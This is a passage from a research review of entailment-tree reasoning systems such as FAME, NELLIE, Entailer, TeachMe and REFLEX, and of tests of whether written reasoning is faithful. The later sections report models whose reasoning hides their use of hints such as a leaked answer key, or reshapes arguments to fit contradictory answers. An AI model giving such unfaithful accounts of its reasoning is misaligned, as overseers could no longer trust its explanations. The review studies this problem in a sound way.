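| A | 0.7 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.2 × 0.7 × 3/9 ≈ 0.05 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.09 | 0.67 |

A has a higher estimated value than B, and the controller ranks it higher, but the search selects B next because one attempt gives little evidence of how good B is.

In the expansion step, the search reaches an action it has never tried and carries it out. The verifier scores the new state, and the controller proposes up to five actions from there. FAME uses the verifier's score where many Monte-Carlo searches would play on at random to the end of a game.

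In **back-propagation**, the new state's score becomes the *Q* of the action that led to it. The search then works back along the path and, for each earlier action, averages the highest *Q* among the actions available next into that action's own *Q*. If the best action after B now has a *Q* of 0.75, B's *Q* rises from 0.58 to (1 × 0.58 + 0.75)/2 ≈ 0.67. The search uses the highest *Q* because a step needs only one good continuation to be worth taking.

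FAME runs 30 simulations for each option, so a question with four options takes about two minutes. Hong and colleagues compared this search with simpler ones that could also carry out 30 actions. Always taking the action the controller ranked highest gave an accuracy of 59.1% on the development questions. Trying five actions and keeping the best result gave 62.0%, and a beam search, which follows several partial trees at once, gave 64.2%. FAME's Monte-Carlo planning reached 67.7%. Its lead over beam search is only six or seven of the 187 questions, so its advantage is uncertain, but looking ahead in some form seems to help.

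### Half of the score is not in the tree

After the search, FAME picks the best state for each option and computes

score(option) = (*V*(best state) + *P*(best state, "End: proved"))/2.

The second term is the likelihood the controller assigns to declaring the hypothesis proved. Half of an option's score therefore comes from the controller's output, which the tree doesn't explain.

In the Moon example, 30 days would have won on *V* alone. The controller's likelihoods are 0.01 for 7 days and 0.93 for 30 days, so the final scores are 0.25 and 0.96. But suppose one option has a *V* of 0.75 and a likelihood of 0.4, while another has 0.65 and 0.6. The second option wins by 0.625 to 0.575 although its tree is worse, and a user who compared the two trees could not tell why.

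The controller may be responding to how plausible the answer is rather than to the tree, since its input includes the question and the option as well as the partial tree. Its training encourages this, because it learned from the answer key which options to reject, whatever the tree looked like. The gold trees cover only correct options, so Hong and colleagues had the controller generate attempts for all the options in the training questions. They trained it to output "End: unproved" in every state of an attempt at a wrong option. They don't report how often the controller's judgment changed the answer.

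For correct options, the controller learned from the annotators' gold trees and also from its own attempts that the verifier scored above 0.98. In a sample of 100 such attempts, 61 matched the gold tree, 30 had a different but valid tree, and 9 had an invalid one. FAME can therefore learn from valid trees that a comparison with the gold tree would reject.

### Accuracy with the facts supplied

The table shows accuracy on EntailmentBankQA in percent when the system doesn't need to retrieve anything:

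| System | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, trained to add an answer | 50.0 | 35.0 |
| Proof and answer in a single pass | 64.6 | 7.8 |
| Single-pass proof, then halter, with search | 82.9 | 76.2 |
| Selection-Inference | 72.4 | 55.9 |
| Selection-Inference, with search | 83.2 | 72.9 |
| FAME | 91.5 | 78.2 |
| SEER | 92.7 | 85.6 |

Search made a large difference to Selection-Inference, especially with distractors. Splitting selection from inference did not make it more accurate than a model that wrote the whole proof in a single pass and used the same kind of halter and search. The split did improve the traces, since the single-pass proofs contained made-up facts for 40% of the questions on Task 2.

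Chen, Tang and colleagues adapted SEER to the task by replacing the hypothesis in its input with the question and option, and adding a halter that answers from the finished tree. SEER answered about four more of the 340 questions correctly than FAME on Task 1, and about 25 more on Task 2. The models in SEER and FAME each have under a billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for Selection-Inference.

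Chen, Tang and colleagues note that Task 1 is the same as the science part of STREET. There, an ordinary T5-large model answered slightly more questions correctly than SEER but matched few of the gold graphs. High scores on Task 1 are therefore poor evidence of good reasoning. Task 2 is a better test, but its input still includes every gold leaf.

FAME's test accuracy was 67.1% when it had to retrieve its facts from the corpus. Hong and colleagues identified the main problem in each of 50 wrong answers. In 40%, a step was invalid, and in 28%, the conclusion didn't support the chosen option. In the other 32%, the mistake came before any reasoning, when a model turned the question and option into a hypothesis. For example, a question about why sound travels faster in saltwater than in freshwater became the hypothesis that saltwater is likely to travel faster than freshwater.

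### Right answers with unsound trees

Hong and colleagues also had three students judge the trees that four systems gave for their chosen answers to 50 test questions. A step failed if its conclusion didn't follow or merely repeated a premise. A tree was sound overall only if its leaves were true, all its steps were valid and its conclusion supported the chosen answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The figures are percentages:

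| System | True leaves | Valid steps | Conclusion supports answer | Sound overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 100 | 23.2 | 72 | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 100 | 38.3 | 52 | 14 |
| Entailer | 72.8 | 48.0 | 82 | 24 |
| FAME | 100 | 66.0 | 82 | 46 |

ChatGPT answered 46 of the 50 questions (92%) correctly, but only seven of its trees were sound, so at least 39 of its correct answers came with a flawed tree. The arguments in those trees did not produce the answers, unless the model repeatedly reached the right option through bad steps.

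FAME had 23 sound trees, more than three times as many as ChatGPT. With only 50 questions, FAME's true rate could be anywhere from about a third to 60%, but its lead is too large to be due to chance. Even so, its trees were often unsound. Its accuracy on the full test set was 67.1%, so if this sample is typical, roughly a fifth of its answers must have been right despite an unsound tree.

The comparison was not quite even, because FAME had been trained on EntailmentBank trees, while GPT-3 was given six examples and ChatGPT only a description of the task. Both OpenAI models date from late 2022, so these figures don't indicate how well current models would do. They do show that a model can be very good at answering questions but bad at writing a sound argument for its answers.

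### Working down from the answer

*NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) describes a system that works down from the hypothesis, as traditional expert systems did, whereas FAME works up from facts. If a fact in the corpus entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis is proved. Otherwise a language model generates pairs of premises that would together entail the hypothesis, and NELLIE searches for a proof of each premise in the same way. It can also use a retrieved fact as one premise, leaving only the other to prove. A proof is complete when every branch ends in a fact from the corpus or in the scenario that the question describes.

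The main difficulty is that most true premises are not in the corpus, so NELLIE may have to consider hundreds or thousands of ways to break up a hypothesis to find a proof that rests entirely on known facts. It uses templates such as "… is a kind of …" to steer the language model towards sentences that resemble the corpus, and discards pairs of premises that its entailment models reject. Each proof gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and NELLIE chooses the option with the highest-scoring proof. Unlike FAME, it does not add a separate judgment of the option to this score.

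Hong and colleagues cite an accuracy of 43.7% for the first version of NELLIE. A later version, with a 3-billion-parameter model, reached 71.4%. Weir, Clark and Van Durme tested NELLIE on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. Adding the everyday facts those questions need raised its accuracy by 11 to 12 points, which is direct evidence that its answers depend on the facts it can find.

They also inspected 50 of NELLIE's trees for correct answers and found 39 (78%) acceptable. This figure is not comparable with FAME's 46%, because FAME's figure also covers trees for wrong answers. When NELLIE answered wrongly, the most common problem was that it found no proof of the correct option.

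NELLIE sometimes proved a false statement from true facts. One proof concludes that planting a tree harms an ecosystem, because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can have a negative effect on an ecosystem. Another concludes that cutting wood with a saw requires light, because seeing requires light. NELLIE apparently treated "saw" as the past tense of "see". A reader can find the bad step in either tree in seconds, which is what Dalvi and colleagues wanted from the format.

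In 2024, Weir and colleagues built a successor, TreeWise, which uses ChatGPT to suggest premises and can also draw conclusions from retrieved passages before breaking up the hypothesis. The filters trained on GPT-4's ratings improved its trees and also raised its accuracy from 72.8% to 79.2%, or about 22 more correct answers. Systematic search helped too, as accuracy was 68.7% when ChatGPT instead wrote five whole trees for each option and the best-rated tree decided the answer.

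### The price in accuracy

In *BONSAI*, Sanders and Van Durme (2025) compare their own system with several of these. BONSAI breaks each hypothesis into smaller claims, as NELLIE does, but doesn't require a proof. It retrieves evidence for each of the smallest claims, and GPT-4o estimates how likely the claim is, updating the estimate with each piece of evidence. BONSAI multiplies these estimates to score the option. Sanders and Van Durme acknowledge that this gives up the systematic proof of entailment that TreeWise aims for.

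The table shows accuracy in percent for systems that had to find or supply their own facts:

| System | Main language model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NELLIE, first version | T5-large | 43.7 |
| Entailer | T5-large | 53.1 |
| FAME | T5-large | 67.1 |
| NELLIE, later version | T5-3B | 71.4 |
| Entailer | T5-11B | 73.2 |
| TreeWise | ChatGPT | 79.2 |
| BONSAI | GPT-4o | 87.7 |
| BONSAI, with GPT-4o choosing the answer | GPT-4o | 95.6 |
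| GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o | 96.0 |

The rows differ in more than method. Entailer takes its facts from its own model instead of a corpus. The BONSAI figures come from a sample of 1,000 questions that includes some from EntailmentBank's training set, and GPT-4o alone answered standard ARC questions without the corpus. Larger language models probably account for much of the increase from the top of the table to the bottom.

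The most informative comparison is within GPT-4o, which got 96.0% when it answered directly and 87.7% when BONSAI's scores decided the answer. Making the answer depend on the tree seems to have lowered the result by about eight points, but this estimate is rough because the questions and sources of knowledge also differed.

Nearly all of that loss disappears in the version where GPT-4o takes the claims and their scores as input and chooses an option. Sanders and Van Durme suggest that GPT-4o accounts better for how the claims depend on each other. But GPT-4o could answer almost all of these questions without the claims, so it may have answered from its training instead. Sanders and Van Durme accept that this version is less transparent, since the scores in the tree no longer determine which option is chosen.

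## Trees built from the model's own beliefs

FAME and NELLIE take their leaf facts from a corpus, so their trees show what the corpus supports. Entailer (Tafjord et al.) generates its own leaf facts, then uses the same language model to check whether each one is true. It discards the argument if the model classifies any of them as false. The tree is meant to show how the answer follows from the model's beliefs, so that a user who sees a wrong answer can find the false belief behind it.

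### How Entailer grows a tree

One T5 model with 11 billion parameters does three jobs. Given a hypothesis, it writes premises that might entail it. Given a single statement, it outputs a *direct score*, the probability it assigns to the word "true". Given premises and a conclusion, it outputs a *step score* for whether the conclusion follows from the premises, regardless of whether they are true.

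The model learned to score premises and steps partly from bad arguments like the one about the six-legged rabbit. Crowdworkers had labelled about 7,000 premises and 3,400 steps in these arguments.

Entailer works backwards from the hypothesis. In its best configuration it samples six sets of premises for the root and rejects any set in which a premise or the step scores below 0.5. Each remaining set gets the score

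score = *s*(*p*₁) · … · *s*(*p*ₙ) · *s*(step),

where *s*(*p*ᵢ) is the score of premise *i*. Entailer keeps the best set and then tries to support each premise in the same way, to a depth of three levels. One of its trees is:

```
A magnet will stick to a belt buckle             [hypothesis]
|
+-- A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic          [intermediate]
|     +-- Metal is sometimes magnetic            [leaf]
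|     +-- A belt buckle is made of metal         [leaf]
|
+-- A magnet will stick to magnetic metals       [leaf]
```

Suppose the model gives "a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic" a direct score of 0.60. If the two leaves beneath it score 0.95 and 0.90 and the step scores 0.90, the product is about 0.77. This is higher than 0.60, so Entailer keeps the leaves and raises the statement's score to 0.77. If the leaves score only 0.80 each and the step still scores 0.90, the product is about 0.58. Entailer then drops the leaves, and the statement becomes a leaf with its original score of 0.60.

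Raising the score of a lower premise also raises the score of the whole tree. If the other premise scores 0.95 and the top step 0.90, the tree scores 0.51 without the expansion and 0.66 with it. Because the scores are multiplied, each additional uncertainty lowers the tree's score, unlike with the averaging used in FAME.

This rule applies only below the root. The hypothesis always keeps at least one step of support, even if the model is more confident in the hypothesis than in the argument for it, because otherwise some answers would have no explanation.

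Entailer stops extending a tree when further argument no longer helps, while NELLIE stops when it reaches known facts. For example, Entailer's model was unsure whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but confident that armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity, so the tree helped. It was already confident that Jupiter is the largest planet, so splitting that into two claims about mass added nothing.

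Because Entailer rejects premises that score below 0.5 before trying to support them, a true statement that the model wrongly rates as false can't appear in the tree below the root, even if the model's other beliefs imply it.

### Accuracy and errors

Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer on 500 questions from OpenBookQA (OBQA) and 557 from QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, without training it on either set. Choosing the answer by its tree gave 75.2% accuracy on OBQA and 75.4% on QuaRTz, compared with 75.2% and 74.1% for choosing the option with the highest direct score. The QuaRTz difference is about seven questions. Using trees did not lower Entailer's accuracy, whereas it lowered GPT-4o's in BONSAI, but the trees took about six minutes per question. One-step trees took 80 seconds and were about as accurate.

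Entailer and the direct method scored the same on OBQA but answered many questions differently. Entailer was wrong on 51 questions that the direct method got right. If that count comes from the same configuration as the scores, Entailer must also have been right on about 51 that the direct method got wrong, so the choice of method determined whether the answer was correct for about a fifth of the questions.

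Six annotators compared Entailer's trees with explanations from Macaw, an earlier system that explains its answers in free text. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's trees and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They also accepted about 90% of Entailer's premises, and found nearly all the rest vague rather than false. However, all 100 questions had been answered correctly, and each tree had only one step. In Hong and colleagues' stricter check, which included wrong answers, only 24% of Entailer's trees were sound.

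Tafjord and colleagues classified the 51 errors:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 33% | Desert plants grow closer together to conserve water |
| Premise nearly repeats the hypothesis | 20% | "X" rests on a rewording of X |
| Faulty question | 20% | It is unclear whether "animal" includes humans |
| Conclusion doesn't follow | 10% | Old leaves fall in autumn and new leaves begin to grow, so new leaves begin to grow in autumn |
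| Possible explanation treated as certain | 9% | Cooking needs heat and fire gives heat, so cooking needs a fire |
| Exception to a general rule | 8% | Seeds are often inside fruit, so they are often inside a strawberry |

A user can correct a false belief directly, but this doesn't repair a bad inference. Reasoning errors were more common than false beliefs, at 47% in total.

### What counts as a belief

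Tafjord and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. For Entailer, this means a direct score above 0.5. They mention a stricter test, which would also require the model to answer "yes" to paraphrases and implications of the statement, but they don't use it.

The simple definition works poorly when a model contradicts itself. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model affirms both that spiders give live birth and that they don't. By the definition, the model believes both statements, so a tree based on either would count as truthful. Entailer wouldn't detect the contradiction because it never checks whether the model also affirms the negation.

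It makes more sense to treat a model's "yes" as evidence of a belief, which its other answers can strengthen or undermine, than as the belief itself. People may hold contradictory beliefs too, but a belief helps explain behavior only if it helps predict what the believer will do, and two opposite beliefs about spiders don't help with that.

*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) gives a way to measure such contradictions. It deals with whether a conclusion follows from given premises, but the same arithmetic works for beliefs. If *p*(*X*) is the probability that the model affirms *X*, the violation is

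*v* = max(0, *p*(*X*) + *p*(not *X*) − 1).

A model that affirms the spider statement with probability 0.8 and its negation with probability 0.7 has a violation of 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the violation is 0, but only because both are low. A low violation is therefore good evidence of coherent beliefs only if the model also affirms some statements with high probability.

The severity of the problem depends on the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a range of models in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. In each area, they gave the models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions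 ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. Asking a model for a probability also measured its underlying belief quite well, especially in strong models.

This supports the simple test more for current models than for Entailer's T5 model. However, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that although stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation, models broke basic rules of probability more than half the time when the questions came in separate conversations. Entailer scores each statement separately, which is the harder condition.

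A model's answers can also depend on how a question is worded. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of groups of equivalent questions, but on only 50% of the groups with nested negations. A model may also agree with a statement simply because it is put as a yes-or-no question. *The Future of Facts* (2026) links models' acceptance of false statements with sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. Asking about both a statement and its negation would help to expose this tendency.

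### Are the trees faithful by construction?

Tafjord and colleagues call Entailer's trees faithful because the system's answer is defined as the option with the highest-scoring tree. The answer's direct score plays no part in the selection. This is an advantage over RLET and SEER, which build trees for answers they are given.

The guarantee no longer holds if the system compares tree scores with direct scores and picks the answer with the higher confidence. Under this method, the system chose an answer other than the one with the best tree for 16.8% of OBQA questions and 14.2% of QuaRTz questions. Combining the scores did not significantly improve accuracy, so there was little reason to give up the guarantee.

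But the guarantee covers only how Entailer combines the scores. Its trees show the final comparison but not most of the computation behind it. If "metal is sometimes magnetic" gets 0.95, for example, the tree doesn't explain how a network with 11 billion parameters produced that number.

The near-repetitions in the table of errors are the clearest case. If a premise merely rewords the hypothesis, its score is roughly the direct score of the hypothesis. The tree then looks like an argument but contains only the model's guess at the answer.

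The step scorer also reads the hypothesis, so it may accept a weak step because the conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this mistake *belief bias* when people make it. *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) used false and counterfactual statements to test the judgment of facts and of steps separately. GPT-4 judged 87.1% of the statements correctly but only 79.2% of the steps, and always answering "valid" would have scored about 60% on the steps. Newer models may well do better, but the reliability of a tree's score still depends on both judgments.

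*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) makes a similar point about systems that answer questions by running a readable program of small trained modules. If a module labelled "find" has learned to do something else, the program misdescribes what the system does, even though the system ran it. Similarly, a step score is a faithful part of Entailer's explanation only if the scorer actually checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

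Entailer's search makes scoring errors more harmful. It picks the highest-rated argument from those for all the answer options, most of which are false, so it favors arguments that the scorer overrates. Newer models also argue for incompatible conclusions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answered "no" both to a comparison and to its reverse, and changed their arguments to fit each answer.

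In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have a model build a graph of arguments, then apply formal rules to the graph to reach a verdict on a claim. Users can contest parts of the graph. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) calls explanations drawn from such graphs "faithful by construction". That is fair for the step from graph to verdict, but the rules don't explain why the model wrote those arguments.

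Kassner and colleagues make a more careful claim, that their explanations are faithful to the reasoning of the *overall system*, which includes the search and scoring around the model. They make no claim about how the language model reasons internally.

### Letting users correct beliefs

If trees show which beliefs led to an answer, users should be able to correct those beliefs. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) tests this with TeachMe, which adds a memory of user corrections to Entailer without retraining the model.

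In one conversation, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes, with the explanation that a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that pennies are made of copper. TeachMe still answers yes, but its explanation is now that magnets attract copper. When the user rejects this too, TeachMe changes its answer and stores both corrections. It can then correctly answer a later question about a copper pan.

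For each new question, TeachMe retrieves up to five stored facts that share words with it and adds them to the model's input. Because the model might not use these facts, TeachMe also forces it to try an argument beginning with each one. TeachMe then chooses among the arguments using the usual scores.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first simulated a user who supplied the key fact for every training question that TeachMe got wrong. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OBQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz. They then had eight of their colleagues teach TeachMe using five questions, which took about 19 minutes each. Accuracy on 26 related questions, from a set that TeachMe had struggled with, rose from 38% to 55%.

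On OBQA, 74 answers changed from wrong to right, but the net gain was only 22, so about 52 must have changed from right to wrong. Of 50 improved answers that Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined, 12 rested on an irrelevant fact and an incoherent argument. Irrelevant facts could also turn a right answer wrong. One question asks what uses gills to breathe, and TeachMe first chose salmon. After it retrieved the fact that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns, the scores shifted slightly and it chose penguins instead.

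Adding a correction to the input is also a weak way to change a model's belief. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested whether models apply implanted facts in new contexts, keep them when challenged, and represent them internally the way they represent true statements. Prompting and editing a few parameters did poorly on these tests, while further training on synthetic documents did well.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, change the model itself. To find the belief behind a mistake, they give the model the question and its wrong answer and have it fill in the fact that connects them. If the model says swallows have gills, for example, that fact might be that swallows are fish. They then train the model to make such beliefs less likely and the corresponding true ones more likely.

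On unseen questions, accuracy rose by up to 7 to 10 points, depending on the model. On HotpotQA, training against the wrong answers without the beliefs lowered accuracy, so the beliefs seem to matter. But the model is given the answer when it generates the beliefs, so they may support the answer without being the reasons the model used to reach it.

### Making beliefs consistent

REFLEX, the system of Kassner and colleagues, checks for contradictions, which Entailer does not do. It uses Entailer's model to build one *belief graph* per question, covering all the answer options. For every statement, it adds the negation and a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. Another rule requires one answer option to be true, and preferably only one. A typical graph has more than 350 nodes.

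A solver then resolves the conflicts with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for changing a belief is the model's confidence in it, and the penalty for breaking a rule is the model's confidence in the rule. Suppose the model assigns confidence 0.9 to each of two premises, that heating ice melts it and that melting ice leaves a puddle. It assigns confidence 0.8 to the rule that these premises imply that heating ice leaves a puddle, but labels that conclusion false with confidence 0.6. The penalty would be 0.9 for changing a premise, 0.8 for breaking the rule and 0.6 for changing the conclusion to true, so the solver changes the conclusion. If the model had labeled the conclusion false with confidence 0.85, the solver would break the rule instead.

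This overcomes one of Entailer's limits, because the system can accept a statement that the model denies when other beliefs imply it. The table shows the results in percent. Among rules whose premises the system accepts, consistency is the share whose conclusion it also accepts.

| Dataset | Consistency, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
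| OBQA | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 |

The solver's task is to remove conflicts, so higher consistency is almost guaranteed. Accuracy is more informative, and it barely changed, since consistent beliefs can still be false. In one case, the model correctly rejected the claim that river deltas can always provide fresh water, but it strongly believed that deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. The solver changed the correct belief to match the two false ones.

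Kassner and colleagues examined 50 of REFLEX's wrong answers. About 30% lacked an important rule, such as that a person can survive with one lung, and another 30% involved false beliefs that the solver failed to correct. Some rules were also bad, such as the rule that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

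This kind of repair may also suit newer models. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' beliefs are rarely exactly coherent, but that modest adjustments usually make them so. REFLEX repairs each question separately and leaves the model unchanged, so the same contradiction can return in the next question. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes keeping a running record instead. After each answer, a model translates the answer's implications into logic, and a solver checks them against the earlier answers. If they conflict, the solver identifies the statements responsible and guides the repair.

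*VeriCoT* (2025) applies a similar check to a chain of thought. When a step doesn't follow from earlier statements, a model supplies premises from the context or from common sense, and a program keeps only those that don't contradict what is already established. As with REFLEX, a false premise can pass this check.

### From single answers to whole topics

A tree shows only the few beliefs behind one answer. In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) tried to extract a model's understanding of a whole topic as a short list of sentences, which they call a *microtheory*. They had GPT-4 write facts supporting the correct answers to 854 ARC science questions and kept the 20,561 that were general statements. After removing near-duplicates, they selected up to 1,000 facts that best covered the explanations.

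They then used TreeWise to build trees for 249 new questions. With Wikipedia as the only source of leaves, TreeWise found a complete tree for 84% of the correct answers and chose the right option 69.2% of the time. Adding 1,000 selected facts raised accuracy to 73%, a gain of about ten questions. Adding the whole pool raised accuracy to 78% and the share of correct answers with complete trees to 92%. Even with the added facts, TreeWise still found convincing arguments for false hypotheses: for at least 14% of the questions, it found a complete tree for the correct answer but gave a wrong option a higher score.

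The facts were also less reusable than the word "theory" suggests. The smallest set that fully covered the 744 training questions with proofs had 800 facts, more than one per question. Reuse was harder in medicine, because exam questions often depend on very specific facts. Weir and colleagues estimate that building a pool containing a key fact for 90% of new questions would take about 940 training questions in science and 8,953 in medicine.

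A microtheory is weaker evidence of what a model believes than one of Entailer's trees. GPT-4 wrote the facts, but the method doesn't then ask GPT-4 whether they are true. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) found a large gap between the answers models generate and those they endorse when asked to check them. The trees also come from TreeWise, which uses a different model, so they aren't evidence of how GPT-4 would reach an answer.

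## Comparing the tree with the model's computation

If a system answered a question by combining certain facts, changing one of those facts should change the answer in a predictable way. Researchers can therefore test directly whether a tree describes the computation. They can change a fact in the text the model reads or writes, or in the intermediate numbers the network computes.

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from studies of chains of thought and artificial tasks. No study appears to have run these tests in full on systems that build EntailmentBank-style trees, so the evidence about trees is mostly indirect.

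### Changing one sentence

Suppose a system answers that a suit of armor conducts electricity and gives this tree, a slightly deeper version of one of Entailer's:

```
a suit of armor conducts electricity              [hypothesis]
|
+-- a suit of armor is made of metal              [intermediate]
|     +-- a suit of armor is made of steel        [leaf]
|     +-- steel is a metal                        [leaf]
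|
+-- metals conduct electricity                    [leaf]
```

An experimenter replaces the intermediate conclusion with "a suit of armor is made of wood", removes the hypothesis and the leaves beneath the replaced conclusion, and asks the model the question again. This edit removes the support for the original answer but doesn't imply a new one, because materials other than metal might also conduct electricity. To get a definite prediction, the experimenter also has to add a fact such as "wood does not conduct electricity", so that the edited tree implies the answer is no.

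| Answer after the edit | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No | The model can use this sentence when it reads it | Whether it used the original sentence to reach its original answer |
| Yes | The model doesn't need the written sentence | Whether it made the same inference from its own knowledge of armor |
| "Unknown" or nonsense | The edit disturbed the model | Whether the content of the sentence mattered |

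The model probably learned a lot about armor in training, which makes both a yes and a no hard to interpret. If it still answers yes, it may have recalled that armor is metal and drawn the conclusion as in the original tree, or it may have recalled that armor conducts electricity, with no inference. If it switches to no, it may have based the new answer on the edited text and the first answer on what it learned in training. A useful control is to reword the sentence without changing its meaning. If that also changes the answer, the effect of the first edit is only weak evidence of how the model reached its original answer.

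Replacing "armor", "metal" and "wood" with invented words would prevent the model from answering from memory. The result would show whether the model can reason from a tree, but not how it answers ordinary science questions, where it could rely on memory.

For most existing tree builders, the design determines whether editing the tree can change the answer. RLET and SEER receive the answer before they build the tree, so no edit to the tree can change it. In Entailer, lowering a leaf's score can change the answer, but only because a program compares the trees' scores. Editing the reasoning is a more informative test when a model writes its reasoning, reads it back and then answers, as in a chain of thought.

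### Cutting and corrupting written reasoning

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that cues in a prompt can bias a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning itself. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the first model continued from there.

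In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Here the answer clearly depended on the written steps.

The table shows how much this varied. One score is roughly the average chance that cutting the chain short changes the answer, and the other is roughly the average chance that adding a mistake does.

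| Questions | Accuracy without → with reasoning | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% → 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% → 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% → 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC, harder set | 88% → 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC, easier set | 96% → 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the three science sets, the chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, compared with over 60% on AQuA. EntailmentBank's questions come from ARC, so the model hardly needed its written steps for the questions that people have written trees for. A post-hoc explanation can still be accurate, so this doesn't show that the steps misdescribed what the model did. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, which suggests that the problem grows as models improve.

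Another of their results no longer holds for newer models. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so they concluded that extra computation alone did not explain why written reasoning helped. Redwood Research later tested newer models on questions that require chaining two or three facts, without letting them write any steps. Filler consisting of the numbers from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% with two facts and from 18% to 34% with three. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% and from 5% to 7%. Models can therefore do reasoning the size of a small entailment tree without writing it down, and a tree written afterwards might not match that reasoning.

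### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave the hint test to models trained to reason at length before answering. One of their hints was an answer key in the question's metadata. When DeepSeek-R1 switched to the hinted option, its use of the hint appeared in its reasoning 39% of the time.

A later replication attempt found that the same model acknowledged the hints it used much more often. Differences in judging may explain part of the gap, since two judge models that read the same reasoning disagreed considerably about how often it acknowledged a hint. The rate also depends on the type of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. A single percentage therefore can't describe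 how honest a model's reasoning is in general.

The hint test would not work well on most tree builders, because they take their leaves from a collection of science facts, which can't include a hint such as "the answer key says B". Whenever a hint changed the answer, the tree would fail the test, however well the builder worked. Such a failure might only mean that the explanation is incomplete, as Zaman and Srivastava argue about chains of thought.

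### Editing rubrics, queries and program traces

A rubric or checklist is more like a tree than free prose is, because each entry has a definite role. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on four such structures in *Breaking the Chain*. The models had to fill in a rubric to grade a chemistry answer, answer yes-or-no questions to check a claim, write a query to check a statement against a table, or trace the steps of a short program to predict its output.

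In each task, a fixed rule *C* turns the structure *M* into an answer. For example, the points in a rubric add up to a grade. If someone changes *M* to *M\**, the only correct new answer is *C*(*M\**), which avoids the ambiguity in the armor example. Somov and colleagues first measured how often a model's answer *y* agreed with its own structure, so that *y* = *C*(*M*). They then edited the structure, asked again and measured how often the new answer *y\** equaled *C*(*M\**). The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B, the largest model they tested:

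| Structure | Answer fits the model's own structure | Answer fits the edited structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading rubric | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Table query | 66% | 77% | 56% |
| Questions about a claim | 45% | 12% | 10% |
| Program trace | 74% | 17% | 16% |

When a program trace was edited, the model's answer rarely changed to match, even though it usually agreed with the model's own trace, which made the trace look like a faithful explanation. The program and its input were still in the prompt, so the model could work out the output without the trace. The model mostly followed the edits in the grading task, where it is much harder to guess the grade without adding up the rubric scores. Among the Qwen models, the gap between the first and last columns for program traces grew from 13 percentage points in the smallest model to 58 in the largest.

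A capable model can usually answer a science question without an entailment tree, so a tree that agrees with the model's answer is weak evidence that the answer depends on the tree.

Most models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix a system by correcting the leaves of its trees. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because only the cases the model got wrong needed correcting, and those were probably harder.

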